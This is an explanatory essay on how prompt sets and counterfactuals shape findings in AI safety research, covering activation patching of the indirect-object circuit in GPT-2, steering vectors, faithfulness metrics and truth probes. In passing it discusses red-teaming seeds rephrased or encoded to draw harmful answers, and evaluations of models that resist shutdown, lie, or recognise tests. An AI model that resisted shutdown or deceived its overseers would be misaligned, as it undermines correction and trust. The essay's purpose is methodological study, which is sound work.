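# How the Choice of Prompts and Counterfactual Datasets Shapes Results in AI Safety Research

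## How a set of prompts becomes part of a result

A large language model is a program that receives a text, called the prompt, and continues it. AI safety researchers learn much of what they know about these models by running them on prompts they wrote or chose. Some read the replies to see whether a model gives harmful advice, for example, or resists shutdown. Others look for traces of a concept such as deception in the activations, the lists of numbers a model computes while producing a reply. Researchers then make general claims, such as that a model represents deception or resists shutdown, based on a sample of prompts, which can be a single long scenario or thousands of short questions.

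Nobody can test such a claim on every prompt it covers. An instruction to shut down could reach a model as an email from a systems administrator, as a line in the instructions that a company places ahead of the conversation, or as a script that the model comes across while working. Each could be polite or curt, temporary or final. The claim "the model resists shutdown" covers all of these, but a study uses only one or a few, and its headline number does not reflect the rest. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines attempts to detect whether a model recognises that it is under test, and describes the wording of the prompt as a free parameter of the method. The method calls for "a prompt that announces an evaluation", but many different prompts fit that phrase and the method has no rule for choosing among them.

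### What a comparison of two prompt sets measures

Researchers usually compare a model's response to one set of prompts with its response to a second set, because the response to one set alone could be due to anything in those prompts.

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a model do a given job. It requires a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour under study, and a corrupted prompt, which is altered so that the behaviour changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the clean prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". A corrupted version could be "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the clean prompt, replacing one activation with its saved counterpart, and checks how far the answer moves from "Rome"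 towards "Paris". Repeating this across the model gives a list of the components that matter. A small set of components said to carry out a behaviour is called a circuit.

The components that patching identifies depend on the counterfactual, the altered input used as the standard of comparison. With the Louvre prompt, patching finds the parts of the model that process the landmark and recall facts about it. With the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", it finds where the model stores the language of the prompt. If both prompts concern the Colosseum, but one is about its city and the other about its country, patching finds the components that determine which fact the model retrieves. Patching misses whatever the two prompts share. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a comparison of Angela Merkel with Joe Biden will miss a component that responds to political leaders in general.

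Other methods use many prompts at once. A contrast pair is two inputs meant to differ only in the concept of interest. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), both inputs contain the same multiple-choice question, but each is followed by a different answer. One answer matches the target behaviour, such as a preference for immediate reward, and the other does not.

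From sets of contrasting prompts a researcher can compute a direction, a vector in the space of activations. The usual recipe subtracts one average from another. Let $h(x)$ be the activation at a chosen layer of the model on prompt $x$, let $C^+$ be the prompts that have the property and $C^-$ the prompts that lack it. The difference of means, in the form that *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) gives for a single layer, is

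$$d = \frac{1}{|C^+|}\sum_{x \in C^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|C^-|}\sum_{x \in C^-} h(x).$$

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues put harmful instructions in the first set and harmless ones in the second, and called the result a refusal direction (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024).

Nothing in the formula mentions harm or refusal, and a short calculation shows why that matters. Suppose that every activation is the sum of a constant, a part due to the concept and a part due to some surface feature such as length, so that $h(x) = h_0 + c(x)\,u + s(x)\,v$. Here $c(x)$ and $s(x)$ are the amounts of the concept and of the feature in the prompt, and $u$ and $v$ are the vectors they contribute. Subtracting the two averages leaves

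$$d = (\bar c^{+} - \bar c^{-})\,u + (\bar s^{+} - \bar s^{-})\,v.$$

The second term vanishes only if the two sets have the same average length. If the harmful prompts are longer, $d$ is a mixture of harm and length, and adding a thousand more prompts from the same two sources will only make the estimate of that mixture more precise. Real activations may not add up this neatly, but averaging still cannot separate one systematic difference from another. Besides length, *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists syntax, vocabulary overlap, answer format and task framing as possible differences. A difference that separates two prompt sets but is not the concept of interest is called a surface confound.

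Directions have two main uses. One is as a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. A deception probe should score lies higher than honest answers. Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three lies score 5, 4 and 2 and two honest answers score 3 and 1, the lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. Surface confounds can push AUROC very high. Several studies had scored their probes for test recognition on the same 400 prompts. Noël gave a classifier only the word counts from those prompts, and it separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993.

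The other use of the direction is as a steering vector. The researcher adds it to the activations while the model runs, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. For example, a researcher might add a refusal direction to try to make a model refuse more often. If $d$ contains length as well as harm, adding it shifts the activations along both.

In red-teaming, testers attack a model to bring out harmful answers. A person or program generates the attacks from starting prompts or instructions, called seeds. A seed might be a request for help breaking into a car, which the attacker then rephrases, encodes or sets inside a story. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a human or automated judge counts as having produced a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish this rate from the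 quantity it should estimate, which is the probability of success over a whole distribution of harmful goals. The seeds stand in for that distribution, so two studies that draw their seeds from different places may be estimating different probabilities. Chouldechova and colleagues give the medical parallel of a trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one.

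### Choices that need no bad faith

Psychologists faced a version of this problem earlier. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions that a study leaves open, such as when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude and which conditions to compare. They simulated data with no real effect, so a test at the usual 5% threshold should have given a false positive in 5% of samples. Letting the researcher choose between two outcome measures, or their average, raised the rate to 9.5%. Letting the researcher also choose the sample size, whether to control for gender and which of three conditions to report raised it to 61%. They also ran a real experiment on 20 students and found statistically significant evidence that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made people nearly a year and a half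 younger.

Simmons and colleagues attributed the problem to ambiguity about the right decision combined with the wish for a significant result, not to malice. Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher who runs only one analysis can still have the problem, if different data would have led to a different analysis. They write the test as $T(y;\phi)$ when the researcher fixes the choices $\phi$ before seeing the data $y$, and as $T(y;\phi(y))$ when the choices depend on the data. Their example is a study of how Democrats and Republicans perform on a mathematics test when its questions concern health care or the military. An effect found only among men would fit the theory because men might be more ideological, but so would an effect found only among women, who might be more sensitive to context. The researcher could report either pattern in good conscience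 as the predicted one.

Writing prompts involves the same kind of choices. A researcher might try out a scenario meant to tempt a model into lying. The model answers honestly, the researcher decides that the scenario was unclear, and a rewritten version produces the lie and goes into the paper. Each step is defensible, but the researcher would not have rewritten the scenario if the first version had produced the lie. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly such options multiply. In its example, three ways to measure something, two ways to process the data, three statistical models and two ways to fit them give 36 analyses of one question, all potentially defensible. The paper recommends multiverse analysis, which runs and reports all of them.

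The parallel with psychology is limited because a false positive from a small sample of students tends to disappear when somebody repeats the study, while a lie that a particular scenario drew from a model will often recur when somebody reruns the scenario on the same model. The finding is therefore real for that scenario, but selecting the scenario distorts the impression of how general the behavior is.

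### Stimuli as a sample

In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), the psychologist Herbert Clark addressed whether a result extends beyond the words tested. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) illustrates the fallacy with two possible titles for the same data from an imaginary brain-scanning study. The first title reports that a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the second that it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Almost any researcher would prefer the second title, but it covers thousands of words that no participant saw, and "chair" alone may have produced the difference. A standard analysis treats the participants as a random sample of people but treats the words as fixed, as though those six were the only ones of interest. Its estimate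 of uncertainty is therefore valid for those six words but too low for a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general.

Recruiting more participants makes the overstatement worse, because the reported uncertainty shrinks while the number of words stays the same. Westfall and colleagues simulated experiments with moderate variation between stimuli and compared the standard analysis with one that accounted for the variation. The correction reduced the standardised effect by 17% on average with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. They also reviewed 100 published brain-imaging experiments and judged that 63 needed such a correction. In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni extended the criticism to tasks and research sites, because psychologists also want their results to generalise across these but don't model how much they vary.

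For language models, the equivalent of the six words is often a single wrapper, the framing text placed around an unchanged task. Noël identifies reliance on one wrapper as Clark's fallacy. A benchmark may contain thousands of test items but still sample only one wrapper.

### Two models under two wordings

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A researcher gives two models 100 tasks each and, partway through every task, tells the model to shut down. A model's score is the share of these instructions it obeys. The researcher has written two versions of the instruction.

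| Invented scores | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

A study using the first wording would find A ahead of B by 15 percentage points, and a study using the second would find B ahead by the same margin. Averaged over both wordings, the models tie. The wordings also differ little in overall difficulty, since the models' mean score is 0.725 under the first and 0.675 under the second. Nine-tenths of the variance among the four scores comes from the interaction between model and wording, meaning that the effect of the wording depends on the model. Noël found a large interaction of this kind when decomposing the variance of scores from real models.

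Sampling noise is the easiest explanation to check. With 100 independent tasks, the standard error of the gap under wording 1 is about 6 points, so chance in which tasks were selected could explain some of the gap. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points, and chance is no longer a serious explanation. If the invented scores are the true ones, the gap stays at 15 points in A's favour. More tasks under wording 1 therefore make the researcher more confident in a ranking that wording 2 reverses, and the researcher can't detect the reversal from the extra data.

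A surface confound might explain it. Suppose that wording 1 requires a reply in a rigid format, that wording 2 does not, and that model B often gets the format wrong, which the scoring program counts as disobedience. B's 0.65 would then partly measure formatting. Adding more wordings with the same requirement would not help. The researcher would have to vary the format separately or test it on instructions unrelated to shutdown. The same problem can arise in research on reading. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes a hypothetical study in which people read one set of sentences more slowly, as a theory predicts, but the real cause is that the words in those sentences are less predictable from context.

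Both scores may also be correct. Suppose the order comes from the company operating the model in wording 1 and from an anonymous user in wording 2. Then model A is more obedient to operators, model B is more obedient to users, and the scores don't conflict. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman make a similar point about statistical analyses in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*: different research questions can have different answers, and pooling them can make the answer to one question look more uncertain than it is. Whether the source of the order is a confound or part of the question depends on what the researcher meant by resisting shutdown. If the claim is about operators, wording 2 is the wrong test. If it is about anyone who might give the order, the study needs both wordings and probably several more, and the average of 0.70 hides the difference between operators and users, which readers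 would most want to know about.

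## Corrupted prompts and the circuits found in language models

The most studied circuit in any language model completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2023) described this circuit in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Many researchers have since studied the same task in the same model, so comparing their results can show how the choice of corrupted prompt affects which parts of a model look important.

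GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Wang and colleagues placed 26 of them in the circuit. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) summarises how the main types work together. When the model reaches the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has already appeared. The induction heads depend on previous-token heads, which copy information about the first "John" to the word after it. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the sentence's subject) carry the result to the end of the prompt and direct the name-mover heads' attention away from "John", so the name movers copy "Mary" instead. The algorithm is to find all the names, drop any that repeat and output the one that remains. The 26 heads also include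 eight backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues found by disabling the main ones, and two negative name movers, which push towards the wrong name.

### Patching in two directions

Researchers usually measure performance on this task by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the score a model gives a possible next word before converting scores into probabilities. A difference of zero means the model rates the two names as equally likely, and a difference of 2 means it rates "Mary" as about seven times as likely as "John".

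Wang and colleagues used corrupted prompts that contain three unrelated names, such as "Gary and Nora went to the store. Naomi gave a drink to". Researchers call these ABC prompts. A researcher can patch between a clean prompt and an ABC prompt in either direction. To noise a head, as in the Colosseum example, the researcher inserts the head's output from the ABC prompt into a run on the clean prompt and records how far the logit difference falls. To denoise it, the researcher inserts the head's output from the clean prompt into a run on the ABC prompt and records how far the logit difference rises. Repeating either procedure for all 144 heads gives a ranking.

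Noising and denoising can rank the heads differently. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with a made-up circuit in which components A and B feed component C. If C needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the circuit, but denoising only one doesn't restore the behaviour because the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect because the other still works. Noising therefore tests whether a component is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient, so a researcher who uses only one of these methods can miss much of a circuit.

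### What each corruption isolates

Because patching misses whatever the two prompts share, each corruption makes some heads visible and hides others. Heimersheim and Nanda list several corruptions of the John and Mary sentence, including these:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What has changed | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name repeats | The identity and position of the indirect object |
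| Mary and John … Mary | The names trade places throughout | The identity of the indirect object but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name repeats | The detection of a repeated name |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names, and none repeats | All the relevant components |

In the second row, both prompts repeat a name in the same places. A head that only detects the repetition would give the same output on both, so patching it would change nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes like this one for exploring what a component tracks, and wide changes for checking that a proposed circuit is complete.

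An older method adds random noise to the embeddings of key words (the lists of numbers that represent those words at the model's input), so it needs no second prompt. Kevin Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to look for where GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, recalls facts. They added noise to key words such as the name of a landmark, then restored clean activations, and concluded that factual recall happens mainly in the early-middle MLP layers, which process each word separately between the attention layers.

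*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared noise with token replacement, which swaps the key words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". On 145 pairs of factual prompts, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that barely stood out with token replacement. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many neighbouring layers were restored together.

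They also tried both methods on the indirect-object task, either replacing the second "John" with "Mary" or adding noise to it. They averaged over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. When they measured the probability of the right name, token replacement detected one of the three name movers, neither of the two main duplicate-token heads and three of the four S-inhibition heads. Noise detected no name movers, one duplicate-token head and two S-inhibition heads. Neither method detected a head outside the circuit of Wang and colleagues, but each missed important heads, and the two methods missed different ones.

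Noise also made one duplicate-token head appear to harm the model's performance, although the head helps on clean prompts. Zhang and Nanda found that this head's usual attention pattern, from the second "John" back to the first, largely disappears under noise. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that ordinary text does not produce, so they recommend token replacement. They call this evidence tentative. Noise does not always give the sharper peak, since token replacement did so on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that researchers had made little recent use of noise. They add that the corruption sometimes fails, because the model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used.

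### The interaction between a head and the rest of the model

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a formula for the disagreement between noising and denoising. It uses four runs of the model for each head $M$. Write $a$ for the clean prompt, $a'$ for the corrupted prompt and $Y$ for the logit difference. Then $Y(a)$ and $Y(a')$ are the results without patching, $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the result of noising the head and $Y(a', M(a))$ is the result of denoising it. The two measured effects are

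$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

NIE, the natural indirect effect, is what noising costs. PIE, the pure indirect effect, is what denoising gains. The difference between them is the interaction term,

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').$$

INT measures how much the head's effect depends on which prompt the rest of the model is processing, and is zero if the effect is the same whichever prompt that is.

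For example, denoising the name mover L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9) raised the logit difference by an average of 2.575 over 1,000 pairs of clean and ABC prompts, while noising it lowered the logit difference by an average of only 0.294. If the model scored 3.5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one (invented values that cancel out), the denoised run would score 2.575 and the noised run would score 3.5 − 0.294 = 3.206, giving INT = 3.5 − 2.575 − 3.206 + 0 = −2.281. The head can create a strong preference for "Mary" by itself, but a working model loses very little without it.

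Other heads show how much the choice of direction can matter. The ranks are out of 144.

| Head | Type | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |

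The name mover L9H6 ranks second by denoising and third from last by noising. L5H5 shows the opposite pattern because it is an induction head, which contributes only when other heads in the chain are also processing the clean prompt. Restoring L5H5 alone in a run on an ABC prompt has almost no effect.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that backup heads only partly explain how the model compensates when name movers are disabled. Four of the eight backup heads behave like name movers, but disabling all the name movers changed the effect of three of those four by at most 0.02. Some of the compensation comes from the negative name mover L10H7, which normally lowers the logit difference by 1.25 but raises it by 0.27 when the name movers are disabled.

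They also prove a bound on the size of the interaction:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|.$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the head, and the last factor measures how sharply the rest of the computation, $\Psi$, curves. If the clean and corrupted prompts are very similar, the first two factors are small, so noising and denoising should nearly agree. The results in GPT-2 small fit this prediction. On a subject-verb agreement task, where the corruption changes one word between singular and plural, the noising and denoising rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996. On the indirect-object task, the correlation was 0.919 with swapped names and 0.509 with ABC prompts. In GPT-2 medium, which has more layers and heads, the correlation with ABC prompts fell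 to 0.15.

Swapped names make the result depend less on the direction of patching, as the figure of 0.919 shows, but they are not clearly the better corruption, because the noising ranking then leaves all four induction heads outside the top 26. One of these, L5H5, ranks second with ABC prompts. A swapped prompt still repeats a name, so comparing it with the original removes much of what these heads respond to. The cut-off also affects which heads are detected. Zhang and Nanda, who denoised and used their two-standard-deviation rule, detected one of the two main induction heads with token replacement.

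These effects are averages over prompts that all follow a few templates, and the effect on individual prompt pairs varies a lot. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs was larger than the absolute value of the mean. With 1,000 pairs the mean is still precise, but it is a poor guide to what the head does on any one pair.

### Scoring a finished circuit

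Researchers test a proposed circuit by switching off the rest of the model and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Faithfulness, the usual score, is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for the indirect-object circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that this score depends heavily on how researchers switch off the rest of the model.

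Wang and colleagues had replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over ABC prompts, a method called mean ablation. They treated each word position separately, so a head could be in the circuit at one word and outside it at another. Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time. When they cut the connections between components, called edges, instead of replacing the outputs of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores fell when they used activations from a single ABC prompt instead of the average, or when they ignored word positions. Some variants gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Faithfulness was higher when the repeated name came first, as in the John and Mary example, than when it came second. It also rose with the number of ABC prompts in the average.

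Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3 on one prompt, and they are 0.1 and 1 on another. Averaging each over the two prompts and then dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a faithfulness of 98%. Dividing on each prompt and then averaging gives 538%. Miller and colleagues found a few real prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced such extremes mostly to prompts on which the model shows the behaviour only weakly, so the score's denominator is close to zero. They consider this variation largely harmless because the circuit's output on those prompts is not unusually far from the model's.

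Nainani and colleagues found a more serious problem when they tested the circuit on new prompts. Their DoubleIO prompts insert "Mary was happy." before the last sentence, and their TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench." Both names repeat in these prompts, so the three-step algorithm should fail.

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
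|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The model did worse on the new prompts, though on DoubleIO it still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time. The circuit's performance barely dropped, so it far outperformed the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this gap to the test itself. The ablation blocks every path into the duplicate-token heads except the one from the second "John", which effectively singles out "John" as the name to suppress. This made no difference on the original prompts, because "John" was the only name that repeated.

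The researchers then looked for circuits that fit the new prompts. The DoubleIO circuit uses the same 26 heads as the original and adds 10 edges to its 110, for an edge overlap of 92%. The TripleIO circuit adds 20 edges, for an overlap of 85%. A high overlap was likely because the researchers started from the original circuit and restored paths to it. Stronger evidence that the model reuses the circuit comes from their search over all the model's heads, which found no new name movers. The original list of heads therefore still applies to the new prompts, but the simple algorithm that Wang and colleagues inferred from the circuit does not.

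Faithfulness scores also rest on the assumption that the rest of the model has a fixed, supporting role. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been ablated. Because the effect of these heads changes from helpful to harmful when the circuit is ablated, a score from a single condition cannot describe their role.

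### Resampling, rewording and templates

A circuit can also change when the corruption stays the same and only the sample of prompts varies. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. For each model and task, they drew 100 bootstrap resamples, picking prompts at random from the original dataset with replacement, so some prompts appear several times in a resample and others not at all. They extracted a circuit from each resample with EAP-IG, a standard method that approximates the effect of patching every edge and keeps the edges with the highest average scores. They then compared the circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

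The average over models and tasks was 0.561, or about 72 shared edges for circuits of that size. When the researchers paraphrased the prompts instead, the average was 0.799, or about 89 shared edges.

The two averages cover different tasks because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, the task on which the resampled circuits were most stable. Across the five combinations of model and task with both figures, the overlap averages about 0.43 for resampling and 0.80 for paraphrasing.

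Surprisingly, resampling prompts, which repeats some and omits others, changes a circuit more than rewording them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that sampling noise changes individual edges, while the general mechanism is fairly robust to wording. But the conditions may also have differed in other ways. For Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect-object task, the resampled circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 16% for the paraphrased ones. Resampling alone seems unlikely to make circuits that much worse, so differences between the datasets may partly explain the gap in overlap.

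Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index over at least 100 resamples exceeds 0.8. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement would pass, with every resample giving the same circuit. They also varied the counterfactual directly by adding noise to the embeddings at amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its mean, at an amplitude of about 0.2. They argue that reporting such a sweep would help separate components that matter at any strength of corruption from those that matter only in a narrow range.

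Some of this instability comes from approximating the effects of edges and can be fixed. When Méloux and colleagues computed these effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean. With a fast approximation, it was often larger than the mean. Wu and colleagues developed a more principled way to score edges. The circuits it found from separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more.

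Even with better scoring, the circuits researchers find still depend on templates, the sentence frames from which they generate prompts. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. An average over both groups could therefore be stable under resampling and still describe a circuit that the model uses for neither. In one example, Wu and colleagues patched a circuit extracted from one prompt to encourage plural verbs, but the same intervention encouraged singular verbs on another prompt. Anyone who steers a model through a circuit risks the same reversal on templates outside the original set.

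This seems to contradict the DoubleIO result, where a new prompt format reused every head. The unit of comparison may partly explain the difference, since two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them by different edges. The DoubleIO prompts also keep the original sentence and add to it, which is a milder change than moving to a new template.

Changing the inputs to a protein model affected the size of the circuit more than its mechanism. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied ESM-3, which predicts missing amino acids, on sequences in which a segment appears twice. The counterfactual replaced each amino acid in one copy with its closest evolutionary substitute. The circuit for exact repeats needed about 14% of the model's attention heads and MLP layers, and the circuit for approximate repeats, where the copies differ by mutations, needed about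 17%. The larger circuit contained most of the smaller one and worked on both kinds of sequence. The smaller one did not fully recover the model's performance on approximate repeats, so a study of exact repeats alone would have missed part of the mechanism.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against changes in the sample. Their procedure deletes each prompt with probability $p$, runs an ordinary discovery method on what is left and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps an edge if the edge appears in clearly more than a share $\tau$ of the resulting circuits, and it excludes edges on which the runs disagree. With 99.9% confidence, the decision about each certified edge then stays the same after any $r$ additions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

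$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the guarantee covers a single edit. Larger datasets allow more deletion, and Anani and colleagues reached a guarantee of 59 edits. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit was as accurate as the ordinary one with 58% fewer edges, which suggests that many of the ordinary circuit's edges were not needed for the task. The guarantee does not cover a new kind of corruption. Replacing ABC prompts with swapped names, for example, would change every pair in the dataset, which is far more than 59 edits if there are a thousand pairs.

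### Whether disagreement between circuits is an error

One reply to these results is that two circuits can disagree without either being wrong, because different counterfactuals test different things. Miller and colleagues support this with small models that a compiler called Tracr builds from known programs, so the correct circuit is known. In one of these models, a particular edge carries only the positions of the words. Replacing its activation with zeros destroys that information and breaks the program, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Replacing it with the activation from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both inputs, so the edge is left out. Both circuits are correct, and they differ only in whether working out the positions counts as part of the task or is taken as given.

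Three automatic methods that patch in activations from other inputs appeared to make mistakes when earlier researchers graded them against the circuit that patching in zeros would give. Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to work on edges and graded them against the circuit that matched their type of patching, and all three recovered it perfectly. Results may be less tidy in models trained on text. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 compiled programs, so the choice of patching method can affect results much less there than in GPT-2.

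The result for the induction heads is also consistent with the reply. Comparing against ABC prompts tests which heads help detect a repeated name, while swapping the names tests which heads carry the difference between one name and the other. Someone who knew what induction heads do could have predicted that they would matter less in the second comparison.

Bootstrap resampling is harder to defend this way, because the task, templates and corruption all stay the same. If two resamples give circuits that share only 72 of 100 edges, the cause could be sampling noise, approximation errors or several circuits that explain the behaviour equally well. Méloux and colleagues cannot say how much each contributes. Whatever the cause, a researcher who publishes one of those circuits as *the* circuit for the behaviour is claiming too much.

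Noise is an intermediate case. Méloux and colleagues say that using a different amplitude means studying a different question, because each experiment identifies the components that respond to a disturbance of that size. This is true, but few people who study how models identify indirect objects want to know which components respond to an amplitude of 0.2 rather than 0.5. If every change in the result is attributed to a new question, no result can contradict a claimed circuit. The reply is most convincing when the researcher can name the two questions in advance and say which components should drop out of the circuit. It fails that test for the duplicate-token head that appeared harmful under noise, since the head's role on ordinary prompts gives no reason to expect its effect to change sign.

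Templates raise a different difficulty, because the model uses two circuits for what looks to the researcher like one task. Both circuits may be accurate for their own prompts, but it would be a mistake to call either of them the circuit for subject-verb agreement. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit, though they do not yet have a principled way to work out which templates those are.

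## True and false statements used to train truth probes

A truth probe is a classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Researchers hope to use these probes to detect when a model states something it represents as false. To train one, they run the model on statements labelled true or false and save an activation from each, often at the final full stop, where the activation can contain information about the whole sentence. They then fit a classifier to these activations. One simple method subtracts the mean activation of the false statements from that of the true statements, then scores a new statement by how far its activation lies along the resulting direction.

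As in circuit discovery, the prompts determine which differences the method can find. The dispute over truth probes began with the word "not".

### What affirmative sentences leave open

Suppose that every training statement resembles "Paris is in France" or "Paris is in Australia". In the true ones the city and the country belong together, and in the false ones they don't. A probe that detects only this association will classify every statement correctly. Negated statements separate association from truth:

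| Statement | True? | Do the city and country belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |

"Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" share almost all their words but differ in truth. A probe that detects word association instead of truth gives them similar scores, so it ranks false negated statements above true ones.

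Activations may mix truth with association, just as they could mix harm with length in the earlier calculation. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, let $a$ be 1 if the city and country belong together and −1 if they don't, and suppose that $h = h_0 + t\,u + a\,v$. In affirmative statements $a = t$, so the difference of means is $2(u+v)$. In negated statements $a = -t$, so the true ones differ from the false ones by $2(u-v)$ on average. A probe trained on affirmative statements therefore scores true negated statements above false ones by an average of

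$$2(u+v)\cdot 2(u-v) = 4\left(\|u\|^2 - \|v\|^2\right).$$

If the association vector is the longer one, this is negative and the probe does worse than chance. Adding the negation of every statement solves the problem, because $a = 1$ and $a = -1$ are then equally common among both true and false statements. The association cancels and the difference of means is $2u$.

### The negation failure and the remedy

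*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) trained a small neural network on a language model's activations from true and false statements. The network classified 71% to 83% of statements correctly, depending on the language model. To guard against probes learning the topic instead of truth, Azaria and Mitchell trained each probe on five topics and tested it on a sixth, as *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes. This tests whether a probe works on new topics, but not on new kinds of sentence.

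Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that truth probes failed on negated versions of the statements. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, estimated the loss of accuracy at roughly 20%, which would leave little of the original advantage over guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that these methods were unlikely to succeed even if language models have beliefs. One difficulty is that truth correlates with many other properties, such as being widely believed or easy to verify.

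Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built datasets of simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, including negated versions of the city and Spanish-word statements. For false statements about cities, they sampled the wrong country in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so that statements ending in "China", for example, were not disproportionately true. They trained probes on LLaMA-2 models of three sizes, using either one kind of statement or that kind together with its opposite. Training on both improved average accuracy on the other datasets.

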